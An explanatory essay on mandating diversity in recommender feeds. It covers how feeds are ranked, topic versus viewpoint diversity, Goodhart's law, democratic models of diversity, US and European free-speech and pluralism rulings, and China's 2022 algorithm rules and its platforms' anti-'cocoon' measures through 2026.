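# Can regulators require diverse recommendations without the requirement being gamed?

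## What does it mean to require a recommender system to be diverse?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees. The resulting list is the user's feed. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X all use recommender systems, and some governments now want feeds to include a wider range of material than the software would otherwise select. By May 2025 China's internet regulator was acting against "information cocoons", feeds that have narrowed to a user's existing interests. According to Yicai Global's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, responded with a feature that lets users review their recent browsing and adjust their preferences. The social shopping app Xiaohongshu added an "Explore More" button.

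Whether changes like these satisfy a diversity rule depends on what "diverse" means. Suppose a regulator orders video platforms to make their feeds diverse. One user's feed of twenty videos has sixteen about politics, all from the same side, and four about football. The platform replaces eight of the political videos with cooking videos. The feed now covers three subjects instead of two, and politics has fallen from 80% to 40%, but the user still sees no argument from the other side. The platform has complied with the order, and may have acted in good faith, because the regulator never specified which differences between videos count.

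For some purposes, the swap would even be the right remedy. In *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) collected the reasons platforms give for diversifying feeds voluntarily. TikTok's reason is that videos about extreme dieting or sadness may be fine individually but harmful in clusters. Mixing in almost any other videos serves that aim, but it does very little for a regulator who wanted citizens to hear both sides of a political question.

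### How a recommender builds a feed

The way recommender software works also makes cooking videos the easy answer. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the common design from company posts, engineers' papers and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes material that the law or the platform's own policies forbid. What remains can still run to millions of items, too many to examine closely for each user, so a fast and fairly crude step called candidate generation cuts them to about 500 that might interest that user.

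X has published the code for its "For You" feed, which draws candidate posts from two sources. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a search across the whole platform. One model turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, a second model turns each post into another list, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This kind of search favours posts similar to those the user has already responded to.

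Next comes prediction. For each candidate, a larger model estimates how likely the user is to do various things with it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists, among others, how long someone will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it or take a screenshot. X predicts fifteen actions, including unwelcome ones such as blocking the author. A weighted sum then turns the predictions into one score per item:

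score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Suppose, with made-up weights, that a like counts 1, a share 4 and a report −20. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a share and a 0.5% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. The system ranks the candidate posts by score.

That sum doesn't depend on any other post, because X's engineers designed their model to score each candidate without access to the rest. The drawback is that ten posts about the same outrage can all score highly. Platforms therefore add a re-ranking step, which adjusts the list as a whole. This step is usually where they apply two techniques that recur in diversity rules: de-duplication, which removes nearly identical items, and dispersal, which spaces similar items apart. Instagram, as Thorburn and colleagues report, penalises successive posts from the same author in its Explore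 view, and YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar items may appear in any stretch of the list. Since users see only the top of the list, moving an item down often has the same effect as removing it.

Platforms measure similarity using whatever labels they have. X's code includes an "Author Diversity Scorer", which lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, but it would not affect twenty posts by twenty different members of one party. *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes methods used on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users, where every video has a category at three levels of detail. A clip of someone playing drums is labelled "Music", then "Musical instrument", then "Drum kit". One method estimates how much a user would enjoy each category and deliberately tries some whose appeal is uncertain. Another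 occasionally lowers the scores of a category the user has watched heavily and raises those of a fresh one. These methods were tested on more than ten million users, and they diversify by subject matter. A platform that increases diversity with its existing tools will therefore mostly recommend a wider range of subjects.

Bengani and colleagues also point out that re-ranking can only rearrange the items that candidate generation has supplied. If none of the 500 candidates comes from the other political side, re-ranking can't add one. A diversity requirement that applies only to re-ranking therefore leaves candidate generation, the stage that removes the most items, unchanged. Li and colleagues tried diversity methods at several stages and got their best results in the detailed ranking, before the final re-ranking.

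Some companies have tried to replace the multi-stage pipeline with a single model that generates the feed directly. The best-known attempt is OneRec, at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, which *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compared with the older multi-stage system on feeds with 400 million daily users. When users were shown the model's choices directly, the time they spent in the main app changed by only 0.01%. When a second model picked from its output, time spent rose by 0.54%. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that OneRec works best as a candidate generator, and its survey of recent systems finds that most still pass between 100 and 1,500 candidates to a separate ranker. The staged description holds for now, but a rule that named a particular stage could become outdated if the engineering changes.

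### Kinds of diversity

In a manifesto on news recommenders, Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) start from a basic definition, under which media content is diverse if it varies in at least one characteristic that someone has chosen in advance. The difficulty is in choosing the characteristics. They can include subjects, perspectives, people quoted, language and style, and a feed can be varied in one of these and uniform in the rest.

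Two of them matter most here. Topic diversity is variety in subjects, such as politics, football and cooking. Viewpoint diversity is variety in the positions taken on one subject, such as arguments for and against a new tax. The platform in the invented case raised topic diversity and left viewpoint diversity at zero. Entertainment services have had little reason to separate the two. Bernstein and colleagues note that diversity there has mainly meant variety of topics, partly in case the service guesses wrong about what the user wants. Viewpoint is also harder for software to classify than topic. Software can easily recognise a cooking video, but people will dispute any judgement about which side a political video is on.

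Diversity can also be assessed at three points. Supply diversity is the variety of what is available, such as the number of independent news outlets in a country. Exposure diversity is the variety of what a recommender shows a person, and consumption diversity is the variety of what that person then reads or watches. A varied supply does not guarantee varied exposure. Bengani and colleagues cite a six-day study of Google News in Germany in which eleven outlets provided 86% of the articles.

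The diversity of what people consume can rise across a whole audience while falling for each person in it. Spotify found that personalised podcast recommendations reduced the diversity of each listener's streams by 11.5% but increased the diversity of podcasts streamed across all listeners by almost 6%. Each person listened to a narrower range of podcasts, but those ranges differed from person to person, so a regulator who measured only diversity across all listeners would have recorded an improvement.

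### What the diversity is for

Most worry about narrow feeds is expressed as a fear of "information cocoons" or "filter bubbles". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the first term in his 2006 book *Infotopia* for a situation in which people hear only what they choose and what pleases them. The activist Eli Pariser coined the second in a 2011 book, after noticing that his conservative friends were vanishing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberal ones. Sunstein attributed the narrowing to people's own choices, while Pariser attributed it to software that filters what people see without asking them. In Chinese, "information cocoon" now largely has Pariser's meaning. How narrow feeds are is an empirical question that the popularity of these terms doesn't settle.

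Another fear is that narrow feeds divide people politically. Affective polarization is dislike of people in the opposing camp, while issue polarization is the distance between the camps' policy positions. One can change without the other. Two parties may agree more than they used to about pensions while their supporters have come to detest each other, and a feed that showed people what their opponents actually propose might reduce misunderstanding without making people like their opponents any more. A legislator who hopes that diverse feeds will "reduce polarization" needs to specify which kind before anyone can check whether the feeds worked.

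### Goodhart's law

None of these goals is easy to measure, so a regulator has to use a measurable stand-in, or proxy, such as the number of topics in a feed. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when it published his work in 1970 on an equation that predicted how much money people and firms would hold, given their incomes and interest rates (Goodhart, 1997, *Whither Now?*). The relationship looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could control the money supply by moving interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending. The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the equation no longer predicted broad money, the Bank's preferred measure,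 well. Critics blamed loose policy. Goodhart thought that banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Broad money therefore grew for reasons that had little to do with what it had previously indicated.

Meanwhile the equation for narrow money, a tighter definition that the Bank was not relying on, kept working. Goodhart noticed that abroad, too, whichever definition of money a central bank had chosen as its indicator was almost always the one whose equation failed worst. He put this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney. As he restates it, once "a government seeks to rely on a previously observed statistical regularity for control purposes", the regularity breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant,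 2018) gives the original wording, which was a little more cautious in that the regularity would only "tend to collapse", and sorts such failures into four variants.

School league tables in England, for example, once ranked schools by the share of pupils who got at least a grade C. This gave schools a reason to concentrate on pupils at the border between C and D, because raising a pupil from a D to a C improved the school's figure, but raising one from an F to an E or from a B to an A did not. The figure could rise even if most pupils learned no more than before.

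A topic count can be gamed in the same way. When no one is optimizing for it, the count may be a fair sign of a broad feed, because people with many interests probably also run into more kinds of opinion. Once a platform must reach a certain count, it has every reason to do so in the easiest way, by adding videos the user will happily watch. Goodharting here means raising the diversity score without serving the purpose of the rule. Douyin has published an interactive demonstration of its recommender which, as Huanqiu (2026) describes it, includes a "random disturbance" slider that turns a uniform list of videos into a varied one. The demonstration is a helpful explanation for the public, and it also shows that a list can be varied without serving the reasons anyone has for wanting variety.

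### From legal text to belief

A government that requires diverse feeds to change public opinion needs the metric to match the legal text, improvements in the metric to change what people are shown, people to pay attention to what they are shown, and that attention to change their beliefs. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others work.

1. From legal text to metric. Somebody has to turn the word "diverse" into something a platform can compute. If the result counts topics, viewpoints have dropped out before any platform has done anything. A law can avoid the word and name techniques instead, as China's 2022 rules do: Article 12 encourages de-duplication and dispersal, though DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the standard English translation, renders the former as "de-weighting". The techniques are checkable. Whether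 they produce the diversity that anyone wanted is left open.

2. From metric to exposure. A platform can raise its score and leave what people see much as it was, for example by placing the unfamiliar items at position forty in a feed that most users leave after ten.

3. From exposure to attention. The opposing video appears near the top, and the user swipes past it. This may also undo the exposure. Li and colleagues give watching for less than three seconds as an example of negative feedback, which in their system makes a category less likely to come up again. A user who keeps skipping the other side teaches the recommender to stop showing it.

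4. From attention to belief. The user watches to the end and thinks exactly what they thought before, or understands the other side better and dislikes it just as much.

The connections up to exposure concern whether a rule changes what people see, and a regulator can hope to inspect them. The later ones concern whether what people see changes what they think. Platforms have much less control over that, so it would be unreasonable to fine a company because its users were unpersuaded. Some diversity rules don't need the whole chain. If a rule aims only to give citizens a fair chance of coming across competing views, it succeeds once those views are in the feed where people will see them, regardless of how people respond.

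## Which kind of diversity should the law aim at, and who may decide?

Giving people a fair chance of coming across competing views is only one possible aim of a diversity rule. People who disagree about what citizens should do in a democracy also disagree about what news citizens should see, and therefore about which feeds are diverse. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) traced this disagreement to rival theories of democracy. She worked out what a liberal, a participatory and a deliberative recommender would show, and briefly discussed a critical one. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, including Helberger, then set targets for all four in *Recommenders with a mission* (2020).

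### Four feeds for one news event

Suppose a government plans to raise the pension age from 65 to 67. Half of the day's articles about the plan support it and a third oppose it. The remaining sixth argue for an earlier pension for people in heavy manual jobs, which no party proposes. These articles mostly quote builders and cleaners. One reader follows football and rarely opens political news. When she does, she picks outlets that back the government. Her feed has room for twelve articles.

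Under the liberal model, twelve football articles could be fine. Citizens may read what they like between elections, provided they hear about crises and know enough to vote. The pension plan could appear on the general front page, outside the recommendations. Helberger adds that nobody should deliberately exclude an opinion, but that no opinion has a right to an audience, so popular views may take most of the space. She also suggests that some filter bubbles are "expertise bubbles", in which interested citizens become better informed. Liberals would object to manipulation, for example by advertisers or political parties, and would distrust a feed whose settings the reader can't understand or change.

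Participatory democrats expect citizens to take part in politics, so recommending only football is not enough. They want everyone to see the pension story, though some readers can get easier articles about it than others. Opinions should appear roughly in proportion to their strength in society. If the day's articles reflect that strength and all twelve places go to the pension plan, the reader gets six articles in favour, four against and two about manual workers. The tone can be rousing, because the aim is to get people involved.

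A deliberative feed would have four of each. On this view, public opinion should come from weighing arguments, and an argument is no better for having more supporters. The feed would favour calm articles that give background and present positions side by side. Vrijenhoek and colleagues require this balance across all recommendations taken together, but not in every list. Helberger also sees a use for personalisation, since a recommender with data on a reader's beliefs can find arguments she hasn't met. This reader might then get more than four articles against the plan. The news service would also have to keep a record of her political views, which a liberal would let her refuse.

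Supporters of the critical model suspect that calm, balanced debate favours people who already know how to speak in the accepted way, so they want more room for people the media usually overlook. Reversing the shares gives two articles in favour, four against and six about manual workers, preferably in the builders' and cleaners' own words, with any anger left in.

So the feed with six, four and two articles meets the participatory target but misses the deliberative and critical ones. Better data wouldn't resolve this conflict. A regulator who orders "diverse" feeds without choosing an aim leaves the choice to the platforms, which have an obvious reason to prefer the liberal aim because it is closest to what they already do. But the liberal argument depends on the feed expressing the reader's own choices, and a feed that a company builds from watch time, with no settings to adjust, may not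 do that.

### What practitioners mean by diversity

Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't rank the four models. They argue that a media company "should take a normative stance", meaning that it should decide with its editors which model fits its mission, and only then choose metrics to match. This is sensible advice for a newspaper, but it is harder to apply to a video platform that has no editorial mission and shows news between dance clips. One company's choice also doesn't bind another, so a legislator who wants the same kind of diversity from every platform has to choose the model for them.

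Practitioners don't agree on what counts as diverse either. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed twelve people at a public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library in the Netherlands, all of which were building recommenders or considering it. The researchers gave each person fifteen items from the organisation's own field and asked them to choose a diverse set of five and explain their reasoning aloud. All but one talked about balancing topics or categories, but their views otherwise differed. Some library staff were content for people to read only comics and manga, while others wanted to push them towards more literary books. One employee of the broadcaster suggested representing parties in proportion to their strength in government, which is the participatory answer, but also counted political outsiders as diverse in themselves, which is closer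 to the critical one. A colleague observed that people there confused giving different users different things with covering one topic from several perspectives.

Twelve people, whom the researchers found largely through their colleagues, can't represent an industry. But the result is more telling than the number suggests, because all three organisations serve the public in one small country, and the researchers had expected them to agree more with each other than with, say, a commercial music service. The researchers conclude that a standard definition is unlikely and that each organisation should spell out what it means. They also warn that without a deliberate choice, the definition may drift towards whatever is easy to count with the available data.

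### The danger in listing viewpoints

If a legislator chooses viewpoint diversity, somebody must decide which viewpoints exist. In the pension case, they would have to decide whether the proposal for manual workers is a third position or a form of opposition, and whether the feed should include people who would abolish state pensions altogether. Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2020) call placing opinions relative to each other extremely complex even for humans, and suggest using political parties as a stand-in for now. No party backs the proposal for manual workers, so that method would leave it out.

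Readers can leave a newspaper that makes such a decision badly, but a state that makes it for every large platform gains power over which opinions count as part of the debate. A government could leave out a movement it fears, or insist on a place for its own position in the name of balance. China's recommender rules combine measures against information cocoons with a duty to promote mainstream values, so the authority that demands variety also sets its limits.

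American courts have taken this danger seriously for half a century. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them. It later stopped California from making a utility enclose a consumer group's material with its newsletter, although the state wanted to offer the public more varied views.

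In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these precedents to social media. Texas had barred large platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint. Texas defended the law as a way to correct the mix of views, though it set no diversity quota, and the appeals court that sided with Texas had accepted an interest in "protecting a diversity of ideas". Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Formally, the justices only sent this case and a similar one from Florida back to the lower courts, which hadn't examined everything the laws covered, and Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the majority's guidance was unnecessary. Even so, in that guidance a majority of the court rejected the most natural justification for a viewpoint mandate.

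The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", with no regard to the platform's own standards, and lower courts have since argued about which feeds that description covers. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida, Robert Hinkle, held that the First Amendment covers "mixed curation" by people and algorithms, because people write the guidelines that help shape the feed. He nevertheless sent the case to trial (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey*).

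Two months later, a judge in California reached a different result on a different law, which requires parental consent before minors can get personalised feeds. In Judge Nelson's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit had already upheld most of an earlier refusal to block the law. TikTok, Meta and YouTube tried again to block it, and Judge Davila refused in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He found that the companies had not shown, at this stage, that their personalised feeds were expressive, and described such a feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

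The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Hinkle considered the whole feed, including what moderators keep out of it, while Davila considered the part that predicts what a user will like. EPIC, a privacy group, had urged the court to separate the two in a brief it filed in the California case. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, replies that a prediction about what will interest someone is an opinion, and that editors routinely make such predictions. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, objects separately on behalf of the teenagers who want to receive the recommendations. The dispute has returned to the Ninth Circuit, where California's attorney general defended the restrictions in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

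If higher courts accept Davila's reasoning, states will have more room to limit personalisation. A mandate for diverse viewpoints would still be much harder to defend, because it could force platforms to promote posts they demote under their own guidelines, and because its purpose would be the one the Supreme Court rejected in Texas's case.

European judges worry instead that a few owners or a dominant party will crowd out everyone else if the state does nothing. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), a company had waited years for frequencies after winning a national television licence. The European Court of Human Rights held that states have a positive obligation to guarantee effective pluralism in broadcasting through their laws and administration. This is why a country such as France can hold its broadcasters to rules on political balance.

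The same court went further in *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), accepting Moldova's decision to revoke the licence of a television channel whose news had repeatedly favoured an opposition party. The channel said the authorities were punishing it for criticising the government. Even when the law permits such a decision, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it protects pluralism or removes a critic. Both judgments concern television, and neither establishes that a state may prescribe the viewpoints in a personalised feed. Bernstein and colleagues wrote in their manifesto that they saw "no fruitful way" of transferring broadcasting regulation to news recommenders.

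### Ways to keep the state out of the choice

One way to avoid the problem is to write rules that don't depend on anyone's opinions. American cable operators once had to carry local broadcast stations, and that rule survived in court. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Moody* that the rule was meant to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable, not to balance opinions. Political neutrality also came up in an October 2026 ruling on Florida's limits on children's use of social media. The appeals court found the limits likely constitutional and observed that they were as likely to affect Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, as Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026).

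A neutral rule for feeds might cap the number of consecutive posts from one account, which wouldn't require anyone to classify opinions. But like X's penalty for repeated authors, it could leave a feed one-sided. Because the rule ignores viewpoint, it is safe for free speech but can't secure viewpoint diversity. States can also require platforms to disclose how their feeds work, and American courts judge such requirements by a different standard, according to Just Security. Disclosure doesn't diversify a feed, but it may help users choose another.

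Europeans often prefer to give sensitive decisions about media to a regulator that ministers can't direct. This reduces the risk that a governing party will define the debate to suit itself, and any good viewpoint rule probably requires it. But the regulator must still decide what to do with the manual workers' proposal. In the United States, independence would help less because the First Amendment binds regulators too. The order to the California utility, for example, came from the state's utilities commission.

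The remaining option is to let users decide. Bernstein and colleagues want legislators to help several recommenders coexist, and Helberger likewise imagines different recommenders for different needs. A law could require platforms to open their feeds to outside providers. In May 2025, Missouri's attorney general announced a similar rule that would require platforms to let users choose third-party moderators. Masnick (2025), in *Missouri AG Thinks Supreme Court Ruling Lets Him Control Social Media Moderation*, argued that the rule contradicts *Moody* because it would override the platforms' own moderation. So a state requirement to offer users a choice may still need a court's approval. User choice also serves the four models unequally. It provides most of what liberals want from diversity, but it satisfies deliberative democrats less, because the football fan can use it to get more football.

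### Does a vague goal make gaming unavoidable?

If a law doesn't specify which kind of diversity it means, a platform can comply with whichever kind is easiest to provide, as with the cooking videos. Some people therefore think that any rule with a goal as vague as "diversity" is bound to fail.

Law often relies on vague goals. Drivers must take reasonable care, and companies must not treat consumers unfairly. No statute lists every careless act, and a driver who kept to the speed limit can still lose in court if the road was icy. Such standards can be harder to game than exact rules, because a judge assesses the conduct afterwards and there is no fixed number to aim for.

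Detailed drafting doesn't solve the problem either. Florida's law barred platforms from using "post-prioritization" on posts by or about political candidates, and defined the term to include placing a post ahead of or below others, which describes every post in a feed. Hinkle concluded that a platform could obey only by shutting down, and the state argued that the provision really meant chronological order.

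One weakness of the comparison with careful driving is that people don't agree on what diversity is for. Judges can apply "reasonable care" because people largely agree that its purpose is to avoid hurting others, and there is usually an injured person to show that something went wrong. A judge with only the word "diverse" to go on would have to pick one of the democratic models, and would then be exercising the power over public debate that worries the critics.

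It is therefore more important for a law to settle its purpose than its numbers. Suppose a law required that people who regularly read about a disputed policy also come across the main arguments against the side they favour. It would set no quota and would leave a regulator much to judge, including which arguments are the main ones. But a platform could not plausibly claim to comply by recommending cooking videos. The law's openly stated aim of changing which opinions people see would make it hard to game, but would probably also cause it to fail in court in the United States.

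## What does China require, and how have its platforms responded?

Chinese courts cannot strike down a diversity rule on free-speech grounds, so regulators there have had more room to experiment. Their main rules are a set of provisions on recommendation algorithms, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with three other agencies at the end of 2021. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover personalised feeds, search filters, generative software and the systems that assign orders to delivery riders, so varied feeds were one of many concerns.

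### What the 2022 provisions require

Article 12, which encourages de-duplication and dispersal, comes closest to a diversity rule. The Chinese term for de-duplication is 去重, which DigiChina translates as "de-weighting", probably by mistake, because 重 can mean "repeated" or "weight" depending on its pronunciation. De-weighting sounds like a broad instruction to hold back whole kinds of content, whereas de-duplication only removes copies. It would not remove twenty differently filmed videos that make the same case against a new tax.

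Article 12's stated purpose is to avoid harming users and prevent disputes. No article mentions diversity or information cocoons.

Article 17 gives users firmer rights. A platform must offer either recommendations that ignore the user's individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. The first option is a non-profiling feed, meaning one ordered without using personal data to predict the user's interests. The platform must also let users choose or delete the tags, such as "football" or "baking", that it uses to target them. Article 17 doesn't require the non-profiling feed to be varied. A platform could fill it with whatever is most popular nationally, so a user who wanted less celebrity gossip might get more.

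Article 6 requires platforms to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the official term for uplifting material that fits the state's outlook. Article 11 lists where such material should appear, including front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows, and requires a mechanism for manual intervention. Yet Article 14 forbids platforms to influence public opinion by controlling trending searches. Read together, Articles 11 and 14 let a platform adjust its trending list to favour approved content but not for its own purposes.

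These duties carry different penalties:

| Articles | Subject | Force | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | De-duplication and dispersal | Encouraged | None listed |
| 17 | Opt-out and control of interest tags | Required | Article 31: a warning and an order to correct; in grave cases or on refusal, suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| 6 and 11 | Promotion of mainstream values | Required | Article 32: action under other laws and rules |

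The maximum fine is roughly $14,000, which is trivial for a large platform, though a suspension of updates would hurt. Neither penalty clause covers Article 12, because it only encourages platforms and so cannot be violated. Regulators can still press a platform whose feeds they consider too narrow. Article 28 lets them assess algorithms, propose corrections and set a deadline. Article 8, which Article 31 enforces, bans models that lead users into addiction, and a feed that endlessly repeats one subject could fall under that ban.

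### The 2024–25 campaign and its checklist

In November 2024, the same four agencies went beyond encouragement and began a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms, which ran until 14 February 2025. TechNode (2024) listed uniform recommendations that create information cocoons as the first target, followed by rigged trending topics, pressure on delivery workers and price discrimination against loyal customers.

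Companies had to check themselves against a list of requirements, which Cai Ming's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* sets out for a law firm's clients. Several items made Article 17 more specific, and an inspector with a phone could test most of them in an afternoon. Platforms may not force users to pick interest tags, and they must show users the tags behind their recommendations. Switching recommendations off must not make the rest of the app worse, and platforms may not repeatedly show pop-ups asking users to switch them back on. When a user taps "not interested", similar content must appear less often.

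The checklist's item on cocoons is looser. Under it, platforms should have measures against cocoons and uniform recommendations, and should use de-duplication and dispersal to diversify their recommendations. They should also promptly summarise the results and cooperate with inspections. The checklist thus let inspectors ask about two techniques that Article 12 only encourages, and explicitly tied those techniques to diversity. Cai advises companies to keep complete documents and data on their strategies, and suggests explaining them with flow charts or pseudocode.

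Neither the 2022 provisions nor the checklist, as Cai describes it, sets a numerical threshold for diversity, such as a minimum number of topics or a cap on similar videos in a row. The checklist does have a pass-or-fail test for prices, which requires the same product to have the same original price for every user.

China sets no quota for diversity, so platforms have no official number to game, but each platform chooses what to measure and reports on itself. Suppose a platform finds that its average user now sees videos from eleven categories a day instead of eight. It can truthfully report this as an effect of its anti-cocoon measures, even if all the political videos still come from one side.

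In November 2025, a voluntary industry standard came slightly closer to setting out something measurable. The Internet Society of China's *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), whose drafters included Kuaishou and Alibaba, tells companies not to hook users by pushing highly uniform content, and recommends dispersing items of the same type. It also recommends varying the types of content, unless a user has explicitly asked for only certain types.

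The standard suggests measuring "content coverage", the breadth of content a recommender covers, alongside accuracy and user satisfaction, but gives no formula or target. If a company calculates coverage for the whole service, the figure can rise while individual feeds narrow, as happened with Spotify's podcasts. The standard also recommends surveying users, but its example topics are coupons, access to promotions, and unwanted notifications and advertisements, not the range of things people see.

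### What the platforms changed

ByteDance, which owns Douyin, has the most influence over Chinese feeds. *Who's Afraid of “ByteDance Time”?* (Wang, 2026) cites figures that put ByteDance's apps at 40.9% of the time people spent on China's 50 most-used apps in July 2026, and those of Tencent, which owns WeChat, at 29.1%.

Both companies described their anti-cocoon work in March 2025, six weeks after the campaign ended, at an event that a CAC department organised in Nanning. *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li Zhengwei, Lei Miaoxin and Zhou Shixing, 2025) reported the speeches. Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, said the company had found that users quickly tire of a feed with only one kind of content, and had therefore made removing cocoons an important goal. He said its ranking model had more than 100 targets, because a system with a single target tends to repeat similar items. Douyin had also given searches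 more influence, so that a user who looks up something new soon sees more of it.

The number of targets alone reveals little. In a weighted sum like the one X uses, a target with a tiny weight hardly affects the order, and ninety of the hundred could be different ways of predicting whether someone will keep watching. Han's point about boredom is more informative, because the risk of boring users gives Douyin a commercial reason to vary its feeds. That makes some compliance likely even without inspections. But it only gives Douyin a reason to show the kinds of variety that prevent boredom, and cooking videos probably do that better than an opposing view on taxes.

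Tencent's vice-president, Chen Yong, said the company's features for breaking information cocoons include a "comprehensive assessment" of content diversity, an easy off switch, a "not interested" button and categories that users can customise. In the remarks that Li Zhengwei and colleagues reported, Chen did not explain what the assessment measures, so an outsider can't tell whether a feed that covers ten subjects from one political outlook would do well on it.

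Xiaohongshu's editor-in-chief, Xu Lei, called the information cocoon a two-way process in which both platform and user have to adjust. The company gives half the traffic in its feed to "users", presumably ordinary people rather than professional accounts. This might diversify authors without diversifying subjects or opinions. The "Explore More" button, which the CAC publicised in May 2025, depends more directly on the user, who has to press it.

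Douyin's preference review also relies on users to act. CCTV's *算法推荐带来“信息茧房”* (2025) describes similar "cocoon assessment" tools that chart a person's recent preferences. In the report, a woman says her father likes videos about healthy living, his phone recommends almost nothing else, and he rarely looks for other things. A chart might surprise him, and he could then add topics such as opera or local history, but he would have to find the chart first. His daughter thinks older people get trapped partly because they are less familiar with the software.

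Platforms also published more about how their recommenders work. Douyin announced ten transparency measures in January 2025 and in March opened a website explaining its algorithm. Xin Yue (2026) reports in *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* that the site had over two million visits in less than a year. That is a lot for an explanation of ranking models, but small relative to China's more than 1.1 billion internet users.

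### What followed, up to December 2026

In May 2025 the CAC praised the new features but said they weren't enough. An official said that some worked poorly and that the quality of recommended content was low, so feeds still fell short of what the public expected. Yicai Global reported that regular inspections would follow. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) also reported that the regulator's complaints ranged from unsatisfactory functions to poor content.

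A later round of algorithm enforcement dealt mainly with issues other than diversity. In May 2026 the CAC announced initial results from a campaign aimed at services such as food delivery, shopping and travel. According to TechNode, 14 platforms had introduced 63 measures and made 139 commitments. The reported examples concern prices, consent to personalisation and the treatment of delivery riders. The totals count what companies did or promised, which is much easier to measure than whether recommendations improved.

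By September 2026, Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie of the China Research Institute for Science Popularization had concluded in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”* (2026) that the cocoon-breaking features were failing. They wrote that platforms generally bury the features deep in the settings menu and almost never promote them, so very few people use them. They added that even when someone does, the feed soon narrows again unless the person responds enthusiastically to the new material. They call this brief change a "day trip" outside the cocoon.

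Wang and Zhang give no usage figures and don't describe a systematic test, so their article is weaker evidence than an audit. Still, their account fits how recommenders learn from skipped videos. Low use would also limit a tool's overall effect. If 1% of users open a tool that doubles the variety of their feeds, the average feed becomes only 1% more varied.

Their remedies include requiring platforms to display the controls prominently and having independent bodies test how many users know about them. They also want regulators to assess whether people use and like a feature, not only whether it exists. Without such checks, the easiest way for a platform to comply is to build a feature that nobody finds. These checks would still not cover what users see after they use the feature.

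In December 2026, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, reviewed the regulator's work in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal. *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang, 2026) lists the launch of "one-click cocoon-breaking" among the achievements, but also names cocoons among the problems that algorithms still cause. Zhuang reports that the CAC's campaigns removed 828 million pieces of illegal or harmful information and acted against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025. He gives no comparable figure for cocoons, reporting only that the features went live.

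### Variety and mainstream values

Weibo, a social network known for its list of trending topics, provides the clearest example of how the diversity measures coexist with the duty to promote mainstream values. Its chief executive, Wang Gaofei, told the Nanning event that media outlets were the source of 96% of the current-affairs topics on the list in 2024, which he presented as a success. Li Zhengwei and colleagues report that Weibo started a scheme that year to get more "positive energy" topics onto the list, with extra traffic for them. Outlets can label their posts, for example as an "official response", and Weibo boosts original posts based on these labels. The number of top-ten topics hosted by media outlets was 90% higher in the second half of the year than in the first.

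The 96% figure covers only current affairs on one list, not entertainment or personalised feeds. It measures where topics came from, so users may still have argued about them from several sides. Wang gave no figure for earlier years, so it is impossible to tell how much the scheme or the 2022 provisions changed. A shared list can also work against information cocoons in one respect, because it shows a football fan and a gardener the same news.

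Under Article 13 of the provisions, online news services need a permit and may not carry news from organisations outside a range that the state sets. If outlets in that range supply nearly all the current-affairs topics, ordinary users have little chance of putting a subject on the national agenda that the outlets would prefer to leave alone. Counting the subjects on the list wouldn't detect this loss of diversity in who gets to raise an issue.

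As long as diversity means variety of topics, the duty to diversify feeds hardly conflicts with the duty to promote mainstream content. Suppose Douyin adds three clips from state broadcasters to the feed of the man who sees only health videos: one about a rocket launch, one about a new bridge and one about the harvest. The same change adds three subjects to his feed and promotes mainstream content, which makes it a particularly convenient way for platforms to break cocoons.

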